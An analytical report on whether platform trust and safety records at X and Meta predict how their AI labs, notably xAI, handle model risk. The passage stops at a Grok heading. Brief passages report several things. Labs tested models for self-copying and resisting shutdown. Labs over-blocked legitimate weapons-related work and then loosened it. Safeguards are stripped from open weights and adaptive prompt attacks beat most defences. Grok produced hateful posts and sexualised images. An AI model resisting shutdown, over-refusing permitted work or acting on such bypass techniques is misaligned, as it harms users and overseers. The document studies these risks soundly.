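# Whether a Firm's Trust and Safety Record Predicts How Its AI Lab Handles Model Risk

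## What a trust and safety record is, and what it might predict

Trust and safety is the internet industry's name for the staff, rules and tools a platform uses to limit abuse by its users. The largest part is content moderation, which means deciding which posts stay up, come down or reach fewer people, and enforcing those decisions. The field also employs engineers, lawyers, researchers and policy writers, and Shulruff and Menking (2026) point out in *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From* that most trust and safety professionals are not moderators.

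Several companies that build advanced AI have long histories of trust and safety work. Meta runs Facebook and Instagram, Google runs YouTube, Microsoft owns LinkedIn, and Elon Musk controls both the social network X and the AI lab xAI. Outsiders have watched these platforms deal with abuse for years, through published figures, leaks, court cases and their own experience as users. They see far less of how the labs handle the risks of their models. A regulator or customer judging such a lab might therefore use the platform's record as evidence. How useful that record is depends on what it measures and which of the lab's risks the outsider is worried about.

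### How platforms police their users, and how they count

Moderation begins with written rules. Meta's run to roughly 80 pages, according to *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations* (Carozza and Nossel, 2025). Carozza and Nossel both sit on the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions. Software applies the rules first. To find child sexual abuse images, platforms compare uploads with shared databases of digital fingerprints of known pictures, according to *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026). For hate speech and scams, where the wording keeps changing, they mostly use classifiers, programs that estimate how likely a post is to break a rule.

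People learn to evade classifiers by misspelling slurs or putting text inside pictures. In *Speed-Running Content Moderation*, a former member of Meta's generative AI safety team recalls that moderation teams came to rely on behaviour instead, such as how fast and in what pattern accounts reshared a post. Human reviewers decide cases that software cannot, and users can appeal decisions they think are wrong.

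The reviewers are often inconsistent. Dave Willner, who helped write Facebook's earliest content policies and later headed trust and safety at OpenAI, described one trial in a talk that Prithvi Iyer (2024) published as *Dave Willner on Moderating with AI*. Twelve full-time employees with a year's experience independently decided which suspected child abuse material Facebook should report to the authorities' clearinghouse. They agreed about 40% of the time.

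The best-known measure of results is prevalence, the estimated share of content views that are of rule-breaking content. Meta estimates it by having reviewers label what was shown in a sample of views, as described in *Prevalence*. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook at 0.07% to 0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, or seven to eight views in every 10,000.

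These figures can move for reasons that have little to do with how hard a company is trying. Meta attributed a rise in the prevalence of violent content over the same months to world events. Its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes a rise in Instagram's nudity figure late in 2025 to better-trained reviewers labelling the samples differently. Rare violations are harder still to measure, because a sample may hold too few of them for a proper estimate, and Meta then publishes only an upper limit. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty at Pinterest, where violations are often rare and human labels cost money.

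Meta measures wrongful removals by precision, which its page *Precision* defines as the share of the content it acted against that did break a rule. At the end of June 2026, precision on Facebook was about 91%, so roughly nine in every hundred actions were against content that broke no rule. Three months earlier, Meta had told the public that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of content. Both figures can be right, because the 0.1% figure is a share of everything people posted.

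According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users in the European Union have contested 165 million moderation decisions since the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, gave them the right to, and platforms reversed 30% of them. Users choose which decisions to contest, so the 30% is not an error rate for moderation as a whole. A group of experts that Facebook commissioned warned in 2019 against treating reversals as the only public measure of accuracy, as the DSA Observatory notes in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*.

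Speed is easier to measure. Moderation teams track the time each decision takes and set targets for it, as the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA) describes in *Metrics for Content Moderation*. Article 15 of the Digital Services Act, which Prighter reproduces in *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires platforms to publish their median time to act on notices of illegal content.

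All these measures share a weakness, which is that the company scores itself against rules it wrote. Ravi Iyer, who worked on moderation data at Meta, gave an example in a podcast discussion, Frazier, Sullivan and Iyer (2025), *AI Safety Meet Trust & Safety with Ravi Iyer and David Sullivan*. He said that a schoolchild who writes "nice sweater" to a classmate may be bullying them, and no policy will catch it. He would rather ask users whether someone has bullied them. An outsider assembling a record should therefore look beyond the percentages at what the company did, such as whom it hired or dismissed, which rules it dropped, and how it responded when something went wrong. People senior to the trust and safety team decide much of this, and trust and safety workers told Shulruff and Menking that they carry responsibility with limited autonomy.

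### How a lab manages model risk

Model risk here means the risk that an AI model causes harm through misuse, malfunction or its own behaviour. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, teaches trust and safety at Stanford. His course slides, *AI Safety Part I* (2026), describe the process that the major labs follow, with some variation. A lab writes principles for the model's conduct, filters dangerous material out of the training data, and trains the model towards answers that human or AI judges prefer. Before release, it attacks its own model, a practice called red teaming, and tests for dangerous capabilities: helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon, writing new software exploits, copying itself or resisting shutdown. One kind of test compares what a bad actor can do with and without the model.

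Test results matter because they show whether a model has reached a threshold in the lab's safety framework. The framework is the lab's published set of rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI's April 2025 framework has a "High" level for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and a "Critical" level for models that could open new ones. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or more than $100 billion in damage. Anthropic first applied its third level of protections in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4.

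Safeguards for a model on the lab's own servers include classifiers that screen prompts and answers, limits on how fast anyone can send requests, and monitoring for suspicious patterns. The company's leaders then decide whether these safeguards are enough to release the model, and in what form. The lab can fix a hosted model centrally within hours or days. If it instead lets people download the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it cannot recall them, and Stamos notes that users can remove the model's tendency to refuse requests in minutes on a home computer. Labs usually release a new model with a system card, which reports on the model's tests, risks and safeguards.

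Product harms are the everyday harms of a deployed AI product, such as sexual images of real people or damaging advice to a child. Catastrophic risks, by contrast, are rare, very large harms from capable models: help with biological or chemical weapons, major cyberattacks, and loss of human control. Public debate often conflates the two, which is the central complaint of the World Economic Forum's *Why we need to make safety the product to build better bots* (2025). Many safety researchers define their goal by catastrophic risks from future systems, according to *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), while trust and safety staff deal with harms that have already happened.

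Labs tend to divide the work in a similar way. David Sullivan, who heads an industry body, the Digital Trust & Safety Partnership, told the same podcast that catastrophic-risk teams, responsible AI teams and trust and safety teams have different training and do not talk to each other enough. If he is right, a company could be careful about one sort of harm and careless about the other, so an outsider would have to predict how it handles each one separately.

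### How alike the two jobs are

| | Trust and safety on a platform | Model risk at a lab |
|---|---|---|
| **Overlap** | | |
| Hostile users | Scammers and harassers adapt to each new filter | Users craft prompts to get round safeguards |
| Pressure to launch | Growth and new features | Competition to release the next model |
| Judgement calls at scale | Which posts to remove | Which requests to refuse |
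| **Difference** | | |
| Frequency of harm | Violations every day | Product harms are frequent, catastrophes rare |
| Feedback | Plentiful: reports, appeals, samples of views | Plentiful on product harms, scarce on catastrophes |
| Source of the content | Mostly users' posts | The model's own answers and actions |

AI labs and platforms share problems as well as vocabulary. Like platforms that wrongly remove posts, labs can restrict too much. Stamos reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both loosened restrictions on weapons-related topics after finding that they blocked legitimate work. Labs are also no closer than platforms to stopping hostile users. In 2025, researchers from three leading labs tested 12 published defences against hostile prompts, and attacks that adapted to the defence beat most of them more than 90% of the time.

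But some of the platforms' best tools have no counterpart at an AI lab. A chatbot conversation usually has one user, so there is no pattern of resharing to reveal a bad actor. The former Meta employee says that safety teams must rely on the content itself, though labs can still look for suspicious behaviour across accounts. There is also no post to take down, because the model writes its answer on the spot, and the lab's main chance to influence that answer comes earlier, in training.

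Most platform veterans see a resemblance between content moderation and AI safety. In *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*, Vykhrest (2025) recognises a pattern from her time on TikTok's safety teams in today's chatbot scandals: a foreseeable harm, a public outcry, then a hurried repair that costs more than building in the safeguard would have. Carozza and Nossel expect AI companies' bans on "impersonation" and "disinformation" to raise the same problems of interpretation that moderators have faced for years. Most of this writing argues that the lessons of moderation apply to AI, not that a company which ignored them on its platform will also ignore them in its lab.

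Some people do treat a firm's record on other risks as a guide to how it will handle AI. Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute, one of the critics whom Hendrix (2025) gathered in *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta's AI Chatbot Policies*, saw Meta's moderation failures recurring in its chatbots. Steven Adler, who once led product safety at OpenAI, made a more general argument in a New York Times essay that DT Next reprinted as *Moral hazard*. He wrote that a company that wants the public to trust it with technology that could shape civilisation must first show that it can manage today's simpler risks. This is hard to fault as a rule for granting trust, but it needs more support as a forecast because, as Adler himself points out, harms to users' mental health are visible and measurable, whereas deception by a future system may not be.

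The main argument against comparing the two jobs is that a platform can learn from millions of mistakes, while nobody can learn to prevent a catastrophe that way. A good moderation team's skills may therefore be of little use in preventing one. Vykhrest grants that advanced AI brings new problems, since these systems generate content, make decisions and act, and may pursue goals of their own. A poor record can also be misleading, because an owner who cuts moderation over his views on censorship might still be frightened of engineered viruses.

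So the argument turns on why the record was good or bad. Skill at catching spam probably stays where it is. A willingness to let users come to harm for the sake of growth is a trait of the people in charge, and could turn up anywhere in the company. Carry-over, the extent to which a firm's conduct in one area of safety reappears in another, has at least three possible routes:

- **The same leaders** may decide both how much moderation a platform gets and when a model is ready, and they set the habits that organisational researchers call safety culture.
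- **Shared staff and tools** can take methods from one job to the other, as Willner did when he moved from Facebook by way of Airbnb to OpenAI.
- **The same commercial incentives** may act on both products, since a company that earns more when people stay longer has a reason to build an addictive feed and, as Ravi Iyer argues, a flattering chatbot.

The AI researcher David Krueger, in *Sociotechnical AI safety*, calls existential risk an externality because the developer collects the profit from a dangerous system while everyone shares the danger. That gives every lab a reason to release too soon. The incentive may make bad handling of risk more common across the industry, but because all labs share it, it does not help distinguish worse labs from better ones.

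### What a prediction has to beat

To tell labs apart, a record must improve on the base rate, the share of all labs that handle the risk badly. Take an invented example. Out of 100 labs, 40 handle some risk badly. A bad trust and safety record turns up at 60% of those 40, which makes 24 labs, and at 30% of the other 60, which makes 18. Altogether 42 labs have a bad record, and 24 of them handle the risk badly:

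(0.40 × 0.60) / (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.60 × 0.30) = 0.24 / 0.42 ≈ 57%

Learning that a firm has a bad record raises the probability that its lab handles the risk badly from 40% to about 57%. Without a bad record, the probability falls to about 28%, since 16 of the remaining 58 labs handle the risk badly. The record is informative, but only modestly. Someone who guessed "handles it well" every time would be right about 60 of the 100 labs, and using the record would raise that to 66.

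The improvement comes entirely from the gap between 60% and 30%. If bad records were equally common in both groups, the probability would stay at 40%, however bad the record. The gap could also be wide for product harms and close to zero for catastrophic ones. The same record would then be a fair guide to whether a chatbot will mistreat a teenager, but useless for predicting whether its maker properly tests if the model can help with bioweapons.

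A forecast may use only what people knew beforehand. Anyone who grades a platform's record after its lab has had a scandal will find warning signs that seemed minor at the time, and will be tempted to count the scandal itself as part of the record. It is safest to settle the grade before looking at what the lab did. Even so, only a handful of companies run both a large platform and a leading AI lab, far too few to estimate the 60% and the 30% with any confidence.

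## Moderation cuts at Twitter and Meta, and what was measured afterwards

Two companies with sister AI labs have sharply and publicly cut back their moderation. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, dismissed much of its staff and renamed it X the following July. Meta loosened its rules in January 2025 and switched off a large part of its automated enforcement. A regulator, several research groups and the companies themselves then measured changes in response times, hate speech and threats. An outsider needs to know how bad each platform's record became, and whether the company's own decisions caused the decline, before treating that record as evidence about an AI lab.

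### Whom Twitter cut

The most detailed staffing figures come from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, which used its legal powers in June 2023 to make X answer questions about online hate. eSafety's *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2024) reports X's answers, which compare its staffing just before the purchase with its staffing seven months later.

| Staff worldwide | 27 October 2022 | 31 May 2023 | Change |
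|---|---|---|---|
| All trust and safety staff, with contractors | 4,062 | 2,849 | −30% |
| Engineers working on trust and safety | 279 | 55 | −80% |
| Moderators on X's own payroll | 107 | 51 | −52% |
| Contract moderators | 2,613 | 2,305 | −12% |
| Public policy staff | 68 | 15 | −78% |

The cuts fell hardest on engineers and policy staff. The number of contract moderators, who do most of the reviewing, fell by only about an eighth. If the total in the first row includes the moderators, as seems likely, the rest of the trust and safety staff fell from 1,342 to 493, a drop of 63%. A platform that keeps its reviewers and loses its engineers may look much the same for a while, because the reviewers still clear the daily queue. It may get worse later, when users find ways around the filters and there are fewer engineers to adapt them.

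Response times got worse, though unevenly. X's median time to respond to a report of hateful conduct rose from 10 hours to 12 for tweets, and from 16 hours to 28 for direct messages. The delay on direct messages matters because X had no software to detect hate there and relied entirely on user reports. In the 16 months that eSafety asked about, X identified 18 hateful direct messages.

The share of reports that X agreed with hardly changed. In Australia, it agreed with 0.86% of reports of hateful conduct before the purchase and 0.75% after it. Either users report a great deal that is not hateful, or the company rejected most reports of actual hateful conduct under both owners.

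The day after he bought Twitter, Musk promised a moderation council with "widely diverse viewpoints" and said that Twitter would reinstate no banned accounts until the council met. Within a month Twitter was reinstating banned accounts under what it called a general amnesty, and in December it disbanded its existing council of outside safety advisers. X told eSafety that it had not replaced those advisers, and that it had assessed the risk of every reinstated account but gave none of them extra scrutiny afterwards. The reinstated accounts included 6,103 that eSafety takes to be Australian, 194 of which Twitter had suspended for hateful conduct.

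X reported all these figures itself. eSafety ruled that X had failed to comply with its notice because the company left out information, some of which it supplied only after the deadline.

The layoffs of November 2022 also removed nearly all of Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, which Rumman Chowdhury led. The team's job was to find and reduce harms from Twitter's AI, and it was unusually willing to publish unflattering results. In 2021 it reported that Twitter's photo-cropping software favoured white faces over Black ones, and that the company's ranking algorithm amplified right-leaning politicians more than left-leaning ones in six of the seven countries studied.

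This cut is the most relevant to how Musk might run an AI lab, because the team tested the company's own models for harm and reported its findings to the company. Musk founded xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, the following year. But the team studied everyday harms, so its dismissal is weak evidence of how he would treat a model that could help someone make a weapon.

### Hate speech on X after the purchase

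Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2025), in *X under Musk's leadership*, studied whether hate speech rose and stayed high, using English-language posts from January 2022 to June 2023, which includes all of Musk's time as chief executive. To identify hateful posts, they collected posts containing any of a list of slurs from five randomly chosen five-minute windows each day. They kept only those that were not sexually explicit and that Perspective, a Google program that scores how toxic a text is, rated toxic with at least 70% confidence.

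The second step matters because people also use slurs to object to them or to reclaim them. The researchers read 100 posts from before the filter and found that 44 were clearly harmful, compared with 91 of 100 posts that the filter kept. They also collected posts containing the words "thing", "any" or "tell" as a baseline for ordinary activity.

The estimated weekly number of hateful posts rose from 2,179 before the purchase to 3,246 after it, an increase of about 50%, while ordinary posts rose by 8%. The increase is 44% without the worst week, which fell in April 2023 during a boycott of Bud Light over an advertisement featuring a transgender influencer.

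The study sampled 4.7 million ordinary posts and about 3,000 hateful ones. Scaled back to the posts the researchers collected, the weekly averages are roughly 38 hateful posts before the purchase and 56 after. That is enough to establish a rise, but the breakdowns by type of hate are less reliable. Posts with racist slurs rose by 42% and posts with homophobic slurs by about 30%. Posts with transphobic slurs rose by 260%, from an estimated 115 a week to 418, but by the same scaling the starting figure corresponds to about two sampled posts a week.

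Weekly likes on hateful posts rose 70%, from 4,158 to 7,066, according to the paper's detailed results, although its abstract says they doubled. Most of the rise came from an increase in the number of hateful posts. Likes per hateful post rose by only 13%, at the edge of statistical significance, compared with 7% for ordinary posts.

These numbers bear on X's main defence, which is that it lets more hateful posts stand but shows them to fewer people. X told eSafety that posts it labels as hateful reach 81% fewer people than comparable healthy ones. If X had been labelling most hateful posts, likes per post should have fallen. But likes are only a rough stand-in for views, and Hickey and colleagues had no view counts from before the purchase.

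Musk had also promised to "defeat the spam bots or die trying". Hickey and colleagues looked for coordinated accounts by checking for identical strings of hashtags, a habit of resharing the same obscure posts, and activity at the same times of day. The amount these accounts posted did not change significantly after the purchase. The researchers then scored random accounts with Botometer, a program that estimates how automated an account looks. Scores were higher among 100 accounts from after the purchase than among 100 from before, but the difference was no longer significant when they weighted the sample towards accounts that posted a lot. Neither test showed a significant decrease. X may have had more bots after the purchase without bots producing a larger share of posts.

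The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, also found an increase. eSafety notes that the institute's weekly average count of English-language antisemitic tweets doubled, from 6,204 to 12,762. *Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots* (2023), by some of the same researchers as the longer study, covered the weeks around the purchase and put the rise in hate speech at about 100%. Hickey and colleagues think their later figure is lower partly because of timing and partly because they dropped one common insult about intellectual disability from their list of slurs.

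None of this shows that the layoffs caused the rise. Hickey and colleagues say they cannot attribute it to any policy at X, and their weekly figures show that hate speech began to climb just before Musk took over, while the old moderation team was still at work. They suggest that users may have anticipated the looser rules Musk had promised. The US midterm elections, held less than two weeks after the takeover, are another possible factor. Later decisions could still have kept the rate high. In April 2023, for example, X deleted the protections for transgender people from its hateful conduct policy.

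### How well Twitter enforced its rules before

How much damage the cuts could do depends on how good enforcement was beforehand. Five weeks before the purchase, researchers happened to collect all 375 million public tweets posted in the 24 hours from 21 September 2022. They captured each tweet about ten minutes after it appeared. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) sampled 540,000 of these tweets, covering eight languages and four English-speaking countries. Three native speakers labelled each tweet in the sample using Twitter's own definition of hateful conduct. Five months after the tweets were posted, the researchers checked which were still online.

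About 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. The missing 20% overstates how many Twitter removed, because the data do not distinguish tweets that the company took down from tweets that their authors deleted. Account suspensions, which are certainly the company's doing, explain the disappearance of only 8.6%.

Harmless tweets also disappear over five months, so the fairest test is whether hateful ones disappear more often. After adjusting for other differences between tweets, scams were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear than neutral tweets, and adult content was 17 points more likely. The difference for hateful tweets was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Violent hateful tweets were no more likely to disappear than other hateful tweets, and several calling for mass violence against protected groups stayed up. Hateful tweets that attracted a lot of engagement were,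 if anything, less likely to disappear. In its last transparency report before the sale, Twitter had nevertheless presented hate speech as one of the categories it acted on most.

Musk took over during those five months, which makes the result harder to interpret. Tonneau and colleagues still attribute the result mainly to the old team, which stayed in place for roughly the first month, when most enforcement probably happens. Excluding accounts that Musk reinstated did not change the result. An earlier estimate for English tweets in 2020 was even lower, with 3.6% gone after a month, and leaked documents suggest that Facebook was removing about 5% of hateful content in 2021.

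In the autumn of 2022, Twitter had about 4,000 trust and safety staff, a council of outside advisers and an ethics team that published its findings, but it left most hate speech up. Anyone who judged the platform by its headcount and committees would have rated its handling of hate speech far too highly. Managers who have since left are also responsible for part of X's poor record, so only what happened after October 2022 can be evidence about Musk, and therefore about xAI.

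Tonneau and colleagues estimate that in September 2022 users posted about 225,000 hateful tweets a day in the audit's eight languages. X told eSafety that by July 2023 it had labelled more than 700,000 hateful posts under its policy of restricting their reach. That total equals about three days of hateful tweets at the September 2022 rate.

Tonneau and colleagues then asked what better enforcement would have cost. Software could not do the job alone, because every classifier they tried either missed much of the hate or flagged large numbers of harmless tweets, many of which were rude but didn't attack a protected group. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI language model released long after the tweets were posted, had the same problem. But the better classifiers ranked tweets well enough that about half of all the hateful ones fell within the highest-scoring 3.2%, so human reviewers could start there.

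In the researchers' simulation, software ranks a day's tweets by how hateful they seem and how much engagement they have already attracted, and reviewers work down the list. Three people read each tweet, at 100 tweets an hour, which is probably more effort than platforms make. One reviewer working an eight-hour day therefore accounts for about 267 tweets:

8 × 100 / 3 ≈ 267

With the number of moderators that X reported in late 2023, a simulated system for promptly removing hateful tweets prevented 24.5% of engagement with them, averaged over six languages. The system did well in German with about 1,000 moderators, but would have needed at least ten times as many in Arabic.

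Preventing 80% of engagement with hate in English would have cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue, or some $66 million. At the researchers' assumed wage of $20 an hour, that would pay for roughly 1,100 reviewers every day of the year. Doing the same in all eight languages would have cost 7.9% of revenue, or about $400 million. The maximum fine under Britain's Online Safety Act is 10% of a company's worldwide turnover.

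The simulation's estimate may be off because it assumes that reviewers reach a tweet soon after it appears and uses revenue from 2021, the last full year that Twitter reported. But the estimated cost is 1.3%, which would still be small if the true figure were a good deal higher. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that hate persisted because of how the company spent its money. If they are right, the failure was a commercial choice that the same managers could repeat with a different product. That makes it much better evidence of how they might run anything else than an inability to detect hate speech would have been.

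### What Meta changed in January 2025

Meta announced its changes under the slogan "More Speech and Fewer Mistakes". Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that the company had been over-enforcing its rules and limiting legitimate political debate. There were four main changes:

- **Fact-checking.** Meta ended its programme of independent fact-checkers in the United States, replacing it with notes that users write.
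- **Rules.** It loosened its policy on hateful conduct throughout the world. Users may now call gay or transgender people mentally ill, for example.
- **Enforcement.** For less severe violations, it switched off much of the software that searched for rule-breaking posts and relied more on users to report them.
- **Ranking.** It went back to recommending political posts, which it had previously played down.

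UltraViolet's *New Report Finds Increase in Harmful Content on Meta Platforms* describes the end of fact-checking and the new hate rules from the viewpoint of campaigners who opposed them. Ynet's *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* reports that Meta's systems automatically removed 35 million pieces of harmful content in the six months before the change in enforcement and 17.2 million in the six months after. User reports, which were supposed to make up the difference, rose only from 3 million to 3.5 million.

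Meta relaxed only some of its moderation. It said it was concentrating on illegal activity and what it calls high-severity violations, and it set up a new team to pursue accounts used to smuggle people or drugs. In the last quarter of 2025 it sent more than 2.6 million reports of suspected child exploitation to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, up from just over 2 million in the previous quarter.

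Meta's pattern of going easy on lesser harms while staying strict about the worst ones gives only weak grounds for hoping that its AI lab will do the same. American law requires platforms to report the child abuse material they find, so Meta's strictness there may reflect the law more than the company's priorities.

### Meta's own figures

Meta's report for the first quarter of 2025 put violent and graphic content at about 0.09% of views on Facebook, up from 0.06–0.07% at the end of 2024. Bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta also said it had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States.

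That last claim does not show that Meta's moderation became more accurate, because a company that halves its automated removals will make about half as many mistakes even if the same proportion of removals are wrong. Measuring a change in accuracy would require Meta's precision, the share of removals that were correct, from before the change. Meta first published worldwide precision figures in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). They were above 90% for Facebook and above 87% for Instagram that quarter, and there was no earlier figure to compare them with.

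Meta's explanations for the rise in violent content changed from one report to the next. *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) says that moderation mistakes in the United States fell by more than 75%, and attributes a further rise in violent content on Facebook to "changes we made to reduce mistakes". This attribution is the closest thing to a causal finding in the evidence on Meta, and it comes from the company itself, which can see its own systems and had little reason to volunteer it. Meta added that it had since taken steps to limit the increase.

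A quarter later, Meta reported increases in violent content on both platforms and in bullying on Facebook. This time it attributed them largely to retrained reviewers, who labelled the samples differently. By then violent content made up 0.19–0.20% of Facebook views, about three times the share at the end of 2024. It is impossible to tell from what Meta publishes how much of that increase came from the labelling, or how much of it users would have noticed. In the last quarter of 2025 the figure fell to 0.15–0.16%, and Meta credited adjustments to its detection software. If that is right, cutting back enforcement would expose people to more violent content.

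Meta has since moved further from human review. In May 2026 it announced 8,000 layoffs, some of them in its integrity teams, which handle trust and safety, according to APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*. MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026) describes a reported plan to have language models do more of human reviewers' work by the end of the year.

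Meta justified the switch as a way to make fewer mistakes, and it has some evidence for this. In one of its tests, the latest language models beat both its existing software and its human reviewers at spotting accounts that impersonated celebrities. Hate speech looks like a harder case, since Tonneau and colleagues found that models handled it badly on their own. In July 2026, *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Meta's AI was deleting Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake, and that users could often appeal only to more AI.

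### Abuse of American lawmakers

In June 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse, published a far more alarming account of the same period. The CCDH is not neutral, and it released the results with a letter asking Meta to restore its protections.

CCDH's researchers selected the 50 Republicans and 50 Democrats in the House of Representatives with the most Facebook followers. They collected nearly 8 million comments on these members' posts from the six months before and the six months after Meta's changes, according to the WIRED story *Threats Against Politicians Skyrocketed After Meta Changed Its Speech Rules* (2026). AI models then picked out comments likely to break Meta's current rules. People who checked the findings found them about 79% accurate, Ynet reports.

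The counts went up steeply, but so did the total number of comments, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million. Dividing one by the other gives a more moderate picture:

| | Comments before | Comments after | Per 10,000 before | Per 10,000 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 | 8 | 14 |
| Hate | 6,900 | 30,000 | 31 | 54 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 71 | 71 |

Threats and hate became around 70% more common relative to everything else people wrote on these pages, but bullying did not.

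The number of threats matters more to a member of Congress than the rate, because there are four times as many to worry about, however many harmless comments arrive with them. Threats against President Trump in the same comments also rose, from 800 to 1,900. The rate is a better measure of how well Meta enforces its rules, but Meta helped to increase the number of comments when it began recommending political posts again. One might have expected comments to fall after the earlier six months, which included a presidential election.

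CCDH argues that abuse rose because enforcement fell, citing the halving of automated removals. The figures for threats and hate fit that explanation. The flat rate for bullying fits it less well, since Meta had cut back automated enforcement there too. Perhaps bullying depends so much on context that the software had never caught much of it. It's also possible that users did not become more abusive. Researchers who collect comments later find only those still online, so they would find more abuse if Meta removed less of it, even if users posted the same amount.

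Meta told WIRED that it could not respond in detail without seeing the whole study, but that the prevalence of hateful conduct had not increased throughout 2025. Meta's claim and the study's findings can both be true, although they appear to conflict.

The main reason is scale. Prevalence is a share of everything people see on the platform, and CCDH looked at the pages of 100 politicians. Meta says that users of Facebook and Instagram produce hundreds of billions of pieces of content a quarter. Suppose the true number is only 200 billion. The 23,100 additional hateful comments in CCDH's sample would then make up about one part in ten million:

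23,100 / 200,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00001%

Even if people saw each of those comments a hundred times as often as an average piece of content, hateful content's share of views would rise by only about a thousandth of a percentage point. Meta reports prevalence to the nearest hundredth of a point, so the fourfold increase in hate against these politicians could have left the published figure unchanged.

Meta's prevalence figure also depends on the rules in force at the time. After Meta stopped treating certain insults as violations, views of those insults no longer counted, so the same mix of posts would have produced a lower figure. CCDH avoided this problem by applying Meta's current rules to both periods.

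An earlier, smaller study had led to a similar dispute. The ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, collected 337,763 comments from the Facebook pages of 30 Jewish members of Congress between January and April 2025. Antisemitic comments rose nearly fivefold, according to The Jerusalem Post, but comments of all kinds had jumped from early February. A Meta spokesman told JNS, a Jewish news agency, that the ADL had itself reported a fall in the rate of antisemitic comments. He also said that all but one of the ADL's examples would have been allowed even before January.

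WIRED sent Meta a list of the abusive comments in CCDH's report, and Meta did not comment on them. Many of them disappeared from Facebook hours before publication. If Meta removed them, it evidently agreed that they broke its current rules, and it had left them up for most of a year or longer. The people who received the threats would know about this kind of failure, but a platform-wide percentage would never reveal it.

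### Too many changes at once

A simple before-and-after comparison at X or Meta combines the effects of several changes that happened close together. At X, the layoffs, the amnesty for banned accounts, the new hate policy and a US election all fell within about seven months. Many users left for rival sites over the same period, and those who stayed may have differed from those who left. Meta loosened its rules, weakened enforcement and recommended more political content in the same month that a new president took office.

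The usual remedy is a comparison group that went through the same events without the change. The ordinary posts that Hickey and colleagues collected partly serve this purpose. They rule out the possibility that X had merely become busier, but not the possibility that people everywhere were angrier that winter. Searching another platform for the same slurs over the same weeks would have helped.

Meta's changes offered a better opportunity to separate the effect of new hate rules from the effect of weaker enforcement, because the rules took effect worldwide at once, while the changes to enforcement and fact-checking began in the United States. Comparing abuse of American politicians with abuse of Canadian ones, for example, might have separated the two effects, but CCDH and the ADL both looked only at members of Congress.

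Measurement methods changed along with the platforms. X cut off Hickey and colleagues' access to its data during their research, so their sample of ordinary posts from 2023 covers five minutes a day instead of 25. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for breaching its transparency obligations under the Digital Services Act. Meta had already changed how its reviewers label samples, and in March 2026 it said it would start using AI to help measure prevalence. Its newer figures are therefore hard to compare with those from before January 2025.

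The companies' decisions are much better documented than their effects. X itself supplied the staff numbers and confirmed that it had disbanded its advisers, and Meta has admitted that its drive to reduce mistakes let more violent content through. The decisions also became public early, which matters for a forecast.

When xAI released Grok in November 2023, an outsider could already have known about the layoffs, the amnesty and the end of the ethics team, and read the first studies of hate speech after the purchase. eSafety's staffing table came out two months later, the longer study of hate speech in 2025 and the audit of old Twitter in 2026. Meta's lab, by contrast, had already been releasing AI models for years by January 2025, so the moderation changes of that month can help predict only what the lab did afterwards.

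## xAI and Grok: an AI lab under the same owner as X

Elon Musk controls both X and xAI, so if conduct carries over from a platform to an AI lab, it should be easiest to see here. xAI's chatbot, Grok, has caused two international scandals over everyday harms. In July 2025 it posted praise of Hitler, and around New Year 2026 it produced sexualised images of real women and children on request. Critics also fault xAI's handling of catastrophic risks, but the evidence on this is thinner and more mixed.

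### How the companies merged

Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a separate company. It bought X on 28 March 2025, and his rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI on 2 February 2026. In its share prospectus, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), SpaceX accounts for both deals as transactions between firms already under common control and warns investors that Musk will be able to decide shareholder votes after the shares go on sale. Rankin (2026) reports in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* that the lab has since renamed itself SpaceX Super Intelligence. It was still called xAI at the time of both scandals.

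X and xAI had separate leaders under Musk for a time. Linda Yaccarino ran X until July 2025, and Musk had not replaced her seven months later, according to *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026). Jimmy Ba, a co-founder of xAI, led research and safety there until he left in February 2026.

Grok and X were closely connected as products. Grok has its own account on X and replies publicly to anyone who tags it in a post. However, Gold reported for CNN in *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’* that X's safety team had little or no oversight of what Grok posted, citing unnamed people who worked on X and xAI. One source also doubted that xAI still used outside tools from Thorn and Hive to check for child abuse images. Thorn told CNN that it no longer worked directly with X, and Hive did not respond.

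If those accounts are right, X staff experienced with abusive images had almost no say over Grok, which was posting images on their platform. Any carry-over from X to xAI would have come mainly through Musk and his commercial aims, because the two companies' safety teams shared so little.

### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

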